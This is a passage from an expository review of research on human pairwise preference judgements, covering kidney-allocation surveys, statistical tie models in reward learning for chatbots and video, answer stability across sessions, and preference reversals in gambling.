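| Dom | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Standard logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random guessing | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

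The paper's text says the ranking uses the answers the models were fitted to, while the caption says it uses the new ones. The caption must be right, because the network reproduced the first 20 answers almost perfectly for most participants and would have ranked first far more often if the ranking had used them.

No single model fit everyone best. Where people could flip a coin, the network was the best fit for slightly more participants than any other model, but its median score was worse than guessing, and it does not explain why anyone declined. Among the other models, Min-δ fit best for 29 people and Max-U for 22. So near-equality seems to be a common reason for flipping a coin, but not the only one. The exact counts deserve little weight, because chance could easily reorder models whose scores differ by a few hundredths on 20 answers. If the computer used the printed formula for Max-U,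 near-equality may also explain some of that model's success.

Max-δ and Min-δ are hard to distinguish from forced answers. For someone who always resamples, the threshold drops out of the formula, and both models give a probability of $\sigma(2[u(i)-u(j)])$. We can learn from these answers which patients a person favours, but not when that person would rather have declined. Max-δ was the best fit for 31 people in the forced group, but this is weak evidence that they find it hardest to choose when one patient is much better, which would be strange.

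McElfresh and colleagues also conclude that Min-δ and Max-δ describe forced answers better than the standard logit does. But the factor of 2 in that formula may explain the better fit. The search covered only attribute weights between −1 and 1, so the doubling would have allowed these two models to represent more decisive people than a logit without it. Min-U and Max-U have no such factor, and in the forced group they did no better than the logit.

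An allocation algorithm has to act for a whole group, so the researchers fitted group models too. They fitted these to half the answers of 100 participants who could flip a coin, then predicted the remaining answers, including those of people who were not in the training data. A single Min-δ model for everyone scored −0.87. A lottery that picked one of the 100 participants at random and used that person's own fitted model did worse, at −0.94, presumably because 20 answers are too few to describe a person well. Other methods that represent disagreement by drawing a random judge, as Freedman's does, may have the same problem, although Freedman fitted one distribution to everybody instead of 100 separate models. The neural network had 2,000 answers to learn from this time, and it did best, at −0.77.

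### Ties in reward models

Developers of chatbots and video generators face a similar problem when an annotator finds two outputs equally good, because the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for a tie. Many discard such pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the makers of the Llama 3 language models, who removed pairs of similar responses. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, instead counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Both of these shortcuts failed to reproduce the forced answers about kidneys.

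Statisticians proposed better options decades ago. In 1967, Rao and Kupper supposed that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. If $d = r_i - r_j$ is the difference between the scores and $\theta \ge 1$ sets the threshold, their model gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d - \log\theta), \qquad P(j \succ i) = \sigma(-d - \log\theta),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In 1970, Davidson instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. With strengths $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and a parameter $\nu \ge 0$, this leads to

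$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + 2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + 2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}.$$

Both tie models reduce to the Bradley–Terry model when ties are impossible ($\theta = 1$ or $\nu = 0$). Davidson's model is also Min-δ in different notation. Dividing every term by $\sqrt{p_i p_j}$ gives the Min-δ formula, with $u = r/2$ and $\lambda = \log 2\nu$. Both models therefore assume that people decline because the options are close, which is only one of the reasons McElfresh and colleagues considered.

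Whether it is safe to drop ties depends on the model. In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is always $p_i/p_j$, so dropping ties leaves the scores intact, but in Rao and Kupper's, dropping them exaggerates the difference between scores. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the decisive answers no longer follow a logistic curve in the Rao–Kupper model.

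### When the form turns ties into wins

If annotators have to choose, the ties are still in the data, but they look like wins. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the consequences for a reward model. They assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and that those who would have declared a tie pick a winner at random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers then learns a difference $\hat d$ that satisfies $\sigma(\hat d) = P(i \succ j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$, which works out as

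$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the learned preference is too weak. With $\theta = 5$, a true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a difference of 3 shrinks to 2.15. The difference never shrinks by more than $\log[(1+\theta^2)/2\theta]$, which is 0.96 here, and the better response keeps the higher score. But a chatbot's training balances reward against a penalty for straying from the original model, so understating the reward difference gives the better response too little weight.

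The formula describes each pair separately, and no set of scores can satisfy it for all pairs at once. For example, two successive differences of 1 would each shrink to 0.58, but the combined difference of 2 would shrink to 1.30 instead of 1.17. A fitted reward model can therefore only approximate these values.

A bigger concern is the assumption that people break ties at random. Question 10 in the kidney study provides a rough test. When participants could decline to choose, 22 favored one patient, 5 favored the other and 35 chose a coin flip. These counts fit a Rao–Kupper model in which the majority patient has 2.5 times the strength of the other. Random tie-breaking would reduce the ratio to about 1.8, but the participants who had to choose voted 54 to 6, a ratio of 9. That ratio is imprecise because only six people chose the minority patient. Still, forcing a choice seems to have made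 the preference look much stronger on this question, the reverse of the bias the formula predicts. When people can see a small difference, they may all break the tie in the same direction.

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose subtracting the predicted bias during training. With $\theta = 5$, this raised the accuracy of a very small model on a public set of chatbot comparisons from 53% to 60%. In a test with a larger model, two language-model judges chose the corrected version in 56% and 54% of the cases where they picked a winner. The researchers had no human tie labels, so they used the same two language models to mark tied pairs among the dataset's more than 160,000 entries. One marked 847 pairs and the other 3,553, a difference large enough to make it hard to treat either as a substitute for human judgement.

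Chen and colleagues also constructed their ties rather than collecting them from people. They worked with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the translation task, they generated 32 candidates for each sentence and treated the two with the closest automatic quality scores as a tie. Performance fell when they added such pairs to ordinary training as if one candidate had won, but not when they used the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of the method, which recorded the pairs as ties. This shows that the mathematics works when the tied options really are nearly equal, as these were by construction.

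### Evidence from human ties

Large-scale human tie labels have come mainly from video generation and Chatbot Arena. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, choosing A, B or a tie for each. They then trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with the Rao–Kupper loss, which accounts for ties. On prompts new to both models, the Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable score differences, while the Rao–Kupper model placed most ties near zero and kept wins and losses well apart.

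This is direct evidence that a reward model can learn from human ties, though it would be surprising if training on ties had not helped the model recognise them. On the benchmark that accompanies the same work, random scores achieved 59% accuracy for motion quality when ties counted as possible answers. Random scores can only do that well by calling nearly everything a tie, so annotators must have tied about 59% of the pairs, which suggests how much information could be lost by leaving ties out. The tie-aware model reached 66%, a modest improvement on always answering "tie".

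Later work on video also uses ties. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, adopt the tie-aware loss but warn that it keeps pushing scores apart on easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, so they cap the score difference on those pairs. *SoliReward* (2025) trains a video reward model with ties but infers them from separate verdicts on each video. It counts any two videos that pass inspection as tied, even though nobody has compared them.

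Researchers debate what a draw means in Chatbot Arena. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analysed about 160,000 comparisons, of which 30–40% were draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as a sign that two chatbots are equally able and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by a relative 0.5 to 3% on average. Draws were 37% more likely for the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely for those it rated most objective, but their likelihood hardly depended on how close the two chatbots' ratings were.

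*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more frequent when the vote was close (the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.58). The two findings may be compatible, because the correlation compares averages over hundreds of votes, which smooth out the differences between questions. Tang and colleagues looked at single comparisons, where those differences matter a great deal. Even in their data, ties were slightly rarer among the most unequally matched chatbots.

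Neither finding counts against tie-aware reward models, because a reward model scores answers, not chatbots. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will probably both say Paris. We can learn little from that tie about whether the chatbots are equally able, but it is excellent evidence that their answers are equally good.

A tie does not show whether both answers were good or both were bad. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) counts cases where both answers are poor as ties in Arena data, and finds that a GPT-4.1 judge had great difficulty recognising ties of any kind that humans had declared. The judge declared a tie on only 4.25% of single questions. Replacing human annotators with such a judge would therefore come close to forcing a choice again, even if the form had a button for ties.

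The tie-aware models also tend to use one threshold for everybody. At $\theta = 5$, the value in the video work, the predicted chance of a tie between two equally good videos is two-thirds, whoever is judging. In the second kidney study, about a fifth of the participants never flipped a coin, and the others seem to have done so for different reasons. Fitting a threshold to each annotator would account for differences in how often people decline to choose. Distinguishing their reasons requires more answer options, such as the separate buttons for "equal" and "cannot compare" that Christiano and colleagues gave to people judging video clips.

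## Asking the same people the same question on different days

People who hesitate between two patients may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday. A survey that asks each question once records only the answer they gave that day. Freedman and colleagues asked their participants about each pair only once, so nobody knows how many of the 151 who chose the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer would have chosen the same patient a week later.

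In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had participants judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the attributes to make the repetition harder to notice. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, and the results cover the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

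In each study, the researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard. On the easy pairs, about 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. The hard pairs involved real trade-offs. In pair 2 of the table below, patient A would gain 10 years of life, supports an elderly relative and has waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. Stability is the share of times that a participant gave their more frequent answer.

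| Hard pair, second study | Share of answers for the leading patient | Average stability | Mean time for usual answers | Mean time for unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
| 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

In the first study, only one of the three supposedly hard pairs divided the participants, and their answers on that pair had an average stability of 89.7%. According to the paper's abstract, participants changed their answers to controversial questions about 10–18% of the time. But in the paper's tables, the range is 10–14% for the four pairs that met the researchers' test of controversy, which was less than 75% agreement.

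These averages combine people who differed widely in how consistently they answered. Twenty participants gave the same answer every time on hard pair 1, while nine gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study were fully consistent on all six pairs.

### Slips, haste and close calls

Slips of the mouse seem unlikely to explain most of the changed answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time, though some surely clicked through the window without reading it.

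Haste doesn't explain the unusual answers well either, because participants took longer over them than over their usual answers on all three hard pairs. The amount of information on the screen also explains little, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes, as they did in the hard pairs, and stability was still 99%.

The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found for changed answers was that the participant valued the two patients similarly. They fitted a weight for each attribute to each participant's answers, then used the weights to calculate the gap between the two patients' total scores. On the hard pairs, participants gave steadier answers when the gap was larger (the rank correlation was 0.54), as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Under this model, a score difference of 3 gives the favoured patient a 95% chance of being chosen each time, while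 a difference of 1 gives 73%.

### A larger survey

The estimates are rough because they come from only 19 and 52 people. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar survey with 1,410 people. Of these, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and had 60 comparisons each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session.

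The patients now had eight attributes: child dependents, years of life gained, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, time on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. In the two easiest repeated pairs, nearly every attribute favoured the same patient. The other four pairs were more evenly balanced. In one of them, patient A had no children and was obese, but didn't drink and had no convictions. Patient B had three children and a normal weight, but had one drink a day and two convictions for violent crimes.

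The researchers define the response stability of participant $i$ on a repeated pair $S$ as

$$RS(S; i) = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ gave their more frequent answer to } S}{\text{number of times } i \text{ judged } S}.$$

The paper introduces this formula as the share of answers that *deviate* from the usual one, but it actually gives the share that match it. A participant who never changes their answer scores 1, and nobody can score below 0.5. Response instability, $1 - RS$, averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair, and was clearly higher for the pairs with more trade-offs.

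These figures probably understate how undecided some people were. The "usual" answer is whichever a person gave more often, so even someone answering at random will have one. A participant who completed three sessions judged each repeated pair six times. In six coin tosses, the more frequent side comes up 66% of the time on average, so pure guessing would produce a measured instability of 34% rather than 50%. The people who stayed for three sessions may also have been more conscientious than the roughly two-thirds who didn't.

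### What 85% stability means

Suppose a participant gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time and the other answer 15% of the time, at random. If a researcher asks the question twice, the participant gives the usual answer both times with probability $0.85^2 = 0.7225$ and the other answer both times with probability $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The two answers agree 74.5% of the time, so they contradict each other about one time in four.

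The same number limits how well any model can predict this person, because the best possible prediction is always the usual answer, which is right 85% of the time. A developer whose model reaches 85% on such questions might keep looking for a missing attribute or a better formula, but neither would make the model more accurate.

This limit applies only if the departures are unpredictable. If the participant chose patient A for the first 17 of 20 repetitions and patient B for the last three, their stability would also be 85%, but a model that accounted for the switch could predict every answer. The stability score does not depend on the order of the answers, so it cannot distinguish a change of mind from random error.

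Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is related to how people deliberate, and so isn't just random noise. In their regression, participants were less stable when they found a pair difficult, took longer to answer, or seemed to base their choices on many attributes. Reaction time had a modest effect. A participant would be about eight percentage points less stable at the slow end of their own range than at the fast end.

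The link with difficulty is weak evidence against noise, though, because random error in the Bradley–Terry model also affects close pairs most. The way difficulty is measured could also create part of the link. The researchers define difficulty as the closeness of the two patients' fitted scores, and a person who answers erratically will tend to get small fitted weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues largely avoided this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

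### Does the person's rule change?

The repeated questions cover only six pairs. To find out whether a person's general way of deciding changes, researchers can fit a separate model to each session and check whether the models make the same predictions. A person shows model instability when the best-fitting rule differs between sessions.

Boerstler and colleagues did this with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For comparison, they simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, such as giving the kidney to the patient who had waited longer and considering the next attribute only if there was a tie.

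| Average agreement between fitted models | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

For simulated people who follow a fixed rule, models learned from different sessions agree less than 90% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. Agreement for real participants was about seven percentage points lower in the first study and nine in the second, which the researchers took as evidence that people change their decision rule between sessions. But the simulated people never made mistakes, and random errors would also lower agreement even if a person's rule stayed the same. A fairer baseline would add errors to the simulation at the rate measured from the repeated questions.

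The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with others. But each model in the top row used only one session, while each model in the bottom row used all of a person's sessions. Having less data lowers the agreement in the top row, so people look less consistent than they are.

Keswani and colleagues used a measure that corrects for chance. They fitted a logistic model to each session and compared the predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. If $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which two sessions' models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then the stability between sessions $j_1$ and $j_2$ is the average over random sets of pairs of

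$$MS(j_1, j_2; i) = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Stability is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that agree no more often than chance would predict.

Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls the correlation positive, but the number and the figure's caption are both negative.) This decline is better evidence of real change than the level of agreement is, because random errors should be just as common after two days as after eight. But the correlation is weak, so elapsed time accounts for very little of the variation, at least within the week or so that the survey lasted.

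### Who changes, and how

To look for different kinds of change, the researchers split the participants at the median of each measure. Most people were either stable on both measures (147) or unstable on both (153). Another 49 gave stable answers although their fitted models shifted, and 55 gave unstable answers although their models stayed much the same.

In the two groups with steady answers, participants' choices came to depend on fewer attributes over time, and the most important attribute gained influence. The groups with unsteady answers kept using many attributes. In these groups, people whose models were also unstable answered faster than those whose models were stable. This suggests haste may matter for some participants, even if it doesn't explain instability in general.

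The researchers also report that, among people who were unstable on both measures, the importance of different attributes shifted strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 between the shift and the session number. However, they defined the shift as a running total of squared changes, which can never fall, so noise alone would make it grow from session to session. The total would grow faster for people with noisier answers, so the comparison between groups doesn't prove a change of values either.

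Another difficulty is that the printed formula for overall model stability adds up the scores for consecutive sessions. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, someone who completed three sessions would have a lower total than an equally steady person who completed five, and might be put in the unstable group for that reason alone.

### What instability does to predictions

Unstable participants' answers were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each participant, using the Bradley–Terry loss on 80% of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was five points for a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors in every group.

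Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can very accurately predict a person who often contradicts themselves. To see whether a model gets worse as its training data age, the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the most unstable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four cases.

The rise in error was fairly small. According to the regression in the paper's appendix, a model trained on the first session would be wrong about 27% of the time for these people after ten further questions and about 31% after 240. For the most stable group, the figures are about 15% and 17%. So most of the difference between the groups was already there by the next session, and only a little built up over the following week. This pattern suggests more noise than gradual change, although a longer study might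 find otherwise.

### How people say they decide

Choices alone don't reveal why someone changed their answer, so for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked participants which attributes ought to matter, then had them choose between patients in three pairs and discussed the reasons for each choice. The last two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that many people changed their answers to them.

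One was the pair described earlier, in which patient A has a dependent but would gain 10 years of life and patient B would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One participant found the question really difficult and decided by the number of years, which favoured B. Another decided that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. A third chose A after imagining that A had a child, for whom 10 years would be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult".

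The third answer shows how a person's choice can change even though their values stay the same. The description doesn't mention a young child. If, on another day, the same participant had pictured a teenager, the ten years might have seemed less important. Several participants told the interviewers that they needed more information and that it might change their decision.

Most participants used rules of thumb to simplify the task. Ten of the 20 applied thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute as more than a simple quantity. One participant considered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. The same person thought a two-year difference in time on the waiting list was too small to matter. Several others thought waiting time became important after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The interviewers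 had therefore influenced the rule they were trying to discover.

Participants also combined the attributes in different ways. Some ranked them in a strict order of priority. One looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Others gave points to each patient. One of them counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then checked that the three included the attributes they cared about most. For some, the importance of one attribute depended on another, so that a patient's dependents mattered only if they were young. When the researchers described several strategies, many participants thought weighing the attributes was closest to their own, but they couldn't say what the weights were.

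Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then decided that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life after the transplant. Six expressed doubt about their judgements. Keswani and colleagues conclude that some people are still forming their preferences while they answer, which fits psychological research on constructed preferences.

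Twenty people are enough to show that these ways of deciding exist, but too few to show how common they are. People's explanations may also be unreliable. In the larger survey, people who completed all five sessions rated the importance of each attribute at the end. Those with the steadiest answers tended to rate more attributes as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

### Building rules of thumb into a model

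An ordinary linear model gives each attribute a fixed weight, so going from no children to one counts as much as going from one to two. This is wrong for someone who only cares whether a patient has any children. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) develops a model that can represent this kind of preference.

The model has two stages. First, a separate function $h_k$ converts the value of each attribute $k$ into points. The function can be a straight line, but it can also level off, jump at a threshold or give every value the same number of points, which removes the attribute from consideration. The model then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the values of attribute $k$ for two patients, the probability of choosing the first is

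$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \big[h_k(x_k) - h_k(y_k)\big]\Big).$$

When $h_k(z) = w_k z$, this is the standard linear model. For the participant who cared only whether there were any dependents, $h$ would be 0 for no dependents and some constant for one or more. The researchers also let the points for one attribute depend on the value of another, as with the people who considered dependents only if they were young.

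Cousins and colleagues derive this form from general assumptions about choice. The order of the patients must not matter, and the probabilities of choosing a over b and b over c must determine the probability of choosing a over c. If the effects of two attributes also combine without interacting, and a technical condition holds, every decision rule that meets these assumptions can be written as above, except that $\sigma$ may be another S-shaped curve. The assumptions describe a single fixed rule, so they don't allow for a change of mind between sessions.

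The researchers tested the model on the answers of 15 participants from one study by Boerstler and colleagues and 40 from another. They left out the repeated questions, fitted each model to 70% of a person's remaining answers and used it to predict the other 30%. They also simulated five people who followed rules of thumb like those from the interviews.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
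|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model with linear weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network, direct prediction | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley–Terry with neural network scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |

For real people, the new model was hardly more accurate than linear weights. Its advantage was larger for the simulated people, but the researchers had given them the kinds of rules that the model was designed to find. The Bradley–Terry model's poor result in the second study is more likely due to its neural network, which had only a few hundred answers to learn from, than to the Bradley–Terry formula, because the logistic model in the table applies the same formula with simpler scores.

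The gain was small, perhaps because each attribute in the first study had only three possible values, so a straight line was rarely far wrong. The best models may also have come close to the limit set by people's inconsistency. If participants contradict themselves on some questions, no description of their rule can predict every answer. Cousins and colleagues could not measure this limit directly because they had removed the repeated questions.

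The stronger argument for the model is that people can inspect it. According to one participant's fitted functions, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The model predicted this person's answers with 78% accuracy. Linear weights reached 76% but did not reveal either rule. A participant could read such a description and say whether it was right, but the researchers have not yet tested whether people understand or accept these descriptions.

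A better description of a person's rule would also help to measure whether the rule changes between sessions. If the true rule contains a threshold but the fitted model is linear, the best-fitting weights will depend partly on which questions were asked. Two sessions with different random questions can then produce different weights even if the person's rule stayed the same.

### Average the answers or follow the latest one?

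Suppose a participant chose patient A in most sessions but patient B in the last two. An algorithm representing this person could treat the later answers as errors and average all the answers, or treat them as a considered revision and follow them. Keswani and colleagues cite a method by Chowdhury and colleagues that tolerates random errors in the feedback, and another by Son and colleagues that gives recent choices more weight. Neither method determines whether a change is an error or a revision.

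Averaging makes sense if the differences come from tiredness, mood or lapses of attention, because their effects are unrelated to the patients and tend to cancel out over many answers. Using only the last of five sessions would discard four-fifths of the data and more than double the random error in the estimated weights.

But averaging can misrepresent someone who has changed their mind. If a participant gave drinking a lot of weight in the first week and decided in the second that it shouldn't matter, the pooled answers would yield an intermediate weight that never matched the participant's view. The case for following the later answers is that people learn from making difficult choices and may simplify their rule as they discover what they care about.

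The same behaviour can support either view. Participants with steady answers relied on fewer attributes as the survey went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that they could have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an algorithm should follow the later answers. But they could also have been tired of reading about eight attributes for each patient, which would make the earlier answers better. Some participants whose answers changed might still be forming a view, while others might think every case deserves fresh consideration.

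A third possibility is that the participant has no preference. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick different ones on different days without any change in their values. Letting participants choose a coin flip would help identify these cases. An algorithm that recorded a firm preference from one such answer would be wrong whichever patient the participant had picked.

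Averaging does less harm for a group than for an individual, but it still distorts the result. If everyone had the average stability of 87.9% on hard pair 3 and departed from their usual answer at random, the observed 72% majority would mean that about 79% of people usually favoured the leading patient. Random error pulls the vote towards an even split without changing the expected winner. On hard pair 2, where the vote was 53% to 47%, Boerstler and colleagues warn that instability makes the majority uncertain. The small sample is probably a bigger problem there, because with 52 people chance alone commonly moves a percentage by about seven points.

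### Data that could separate error from change

One way to test why a person's answers vary is to look at when they change. Suppose three hypothetical participants each judge the same pair of patients twice in each of ten sessions, and each chooses patient A 80% of the time. The first makes random errors that are independent from one answer to the next. The second has moods that last for a day, so both answers in a session always match. The third chooses A in the first eight sessions and B from then on.

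| How often two answers agree | Same session | Consecutive sessions | First and last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error each time | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Moods that last a day | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Lasting change after session 8 | 100% | 89% | 0% |

All three choose A 80% of the time, in expectation or in fact, but the pattern of agreement between their answers differs. The second study by Boerstler and colleagues and the larger survey both repeated the hard pairs within sessions, so their data can be used to compare these patterns. The stability scores hide the difference because they combine repetitions from the same session with those from different sessions. One person's pattern would be hard to identify from only two answers per session, but the average over hundreds of people should be informative.

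Boredom could still explain a lasting change. Boerstler and colleagues recommend experiments that manipulate the possible causes directly. Researchers could, for instance, vary the session length between participants, or show the same pair at the beginning for some and at the end for others. A rest should bring the missing attributes back if people use fewer only when they are tired, but it should make no difference if they have revised their view. Longer gaps would also help, since neither survey lasted much more than two weeks.

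Asking people why their answers changed would provide further evidence. The participant who came to see working hours as a sign of quality of life could explain the change, whereas someone who had misread a number could not. Keswani and colleagues therefore want future surveys to collect explanations and to ask people what they would like the algorithm to learn. Researchers could show participants their two conflicting answers and ask which they stand by, or whether they would accept either. The researchers would have to leave off the dates, because people might otherwise defend the more recent answer just to seem consistent.

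## Asking for a choice and asking for a number

The kidney surveys repeated a question in the same form. When the form changes, people's answers can shift in a predictable direction within an hour. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

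In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in pairs like this one. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The table combines the results for six pairs.

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the risky bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then asked a higher price for the risky one. When they chose the risky bet, they asked a higher price for the safe one only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

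Students reversed even clear preferences. They had marked how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Safe choices that they later reversed had an average strength of 3.10, against 3.06 for those they did not reverse.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while a choice has no such starting point. On average, students asked $3.56 more than the expected value for the risky bets and 7 cents less for the safe ones. In a second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet, and the overpricing disappeared. Reversals after a safe choice fell to 51%, still well above the 27% after a risky choice.

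### Paying people to be consistent

All these bets were imaginary, so the students may not have tried very hard. In a third experiment, 14 students played for money, judged every bet three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. They still reversed 56% of their safe choices but only 11% of their risky ones. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same effect among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

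Grether and Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), partly by paying people according to their answers. Reversals persisted, and by their measure real incentives made them more common. The evidence for the increase is weaker than the evidence that reversals persisted, because a reversal rate covers only people who chose the safe bet, and payment can change which people choose it. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to the form of the answer together with random choice. They note that Cox and Grether managed to make reversals rarer in 1996.

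After the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 11 students their reversals and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three more changed theirs when the experimenter explained how he could exploit them: he would sell them the risky bet at their high price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back at the lower price they had set for it, and start again. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings.

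### Why no utility function fits both answers

Suppose a person has a utility function $u$, which covers bets as well as sums of money and rises with the amount of money. Choosing the safe bet $S$ over the risky bet $R$ means that $u(S) > u(R)$. The lowest selling price $m_S$ is the sum that the person likes exactly as much as the bet, so $u(m_S) = u(S)$, and likewise $u(m_R) = u(R)$. But if the person asks more for the risky bet, then

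$$u(R) = u(m_R) > u(m_S) = u(S),$$

which contradicts the choice. The argument holds for any attitude to risk. It doesn't quite hold for buying prices, because a person who has paid for a bet faces different final sums, and some utility functions then allow a reversal. Yet reversals were more common with selling prices, where no function allows them.

An algorithm would therefore learn a different objective from each set of answers. If a designer fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the choices in the first experiment, it would give safe and risky bets almost equal strength. If the designer instead counted the bet with the higher price as the winner, the model would give risky bets 7.6 times the strength of safe ones. Collecting more answers would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

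Asking for a number does not always give the same result as asking for a price, though. Slovic and Lichtenstein had found earlier that attractiveness ratings, like choices, depend mainly on the odds. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) suggest that people hold the same underlying values in both tasks but combine them differently, adding probability and payoff when they rate a gamble and multiplying them when they price it. For example, if a safe bet scores 0.9 for its odds and 0.3 for its prize, and a risky one scores 0.4 and 0.75, adding gives the safe bet the higher rating, 1.20 to 1.15, while multiplying gives the risky bet the higher price, 0.30 to 0.27.

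### Choices that go round in a circle

People can also be systematically inconsistent when every question has the same form. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) used five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each step from a to e added 1/24 to the probability and took 25 cents off the prize, so e paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Each gamble's card showed the probability as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of one step hard to notice. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing a with e.

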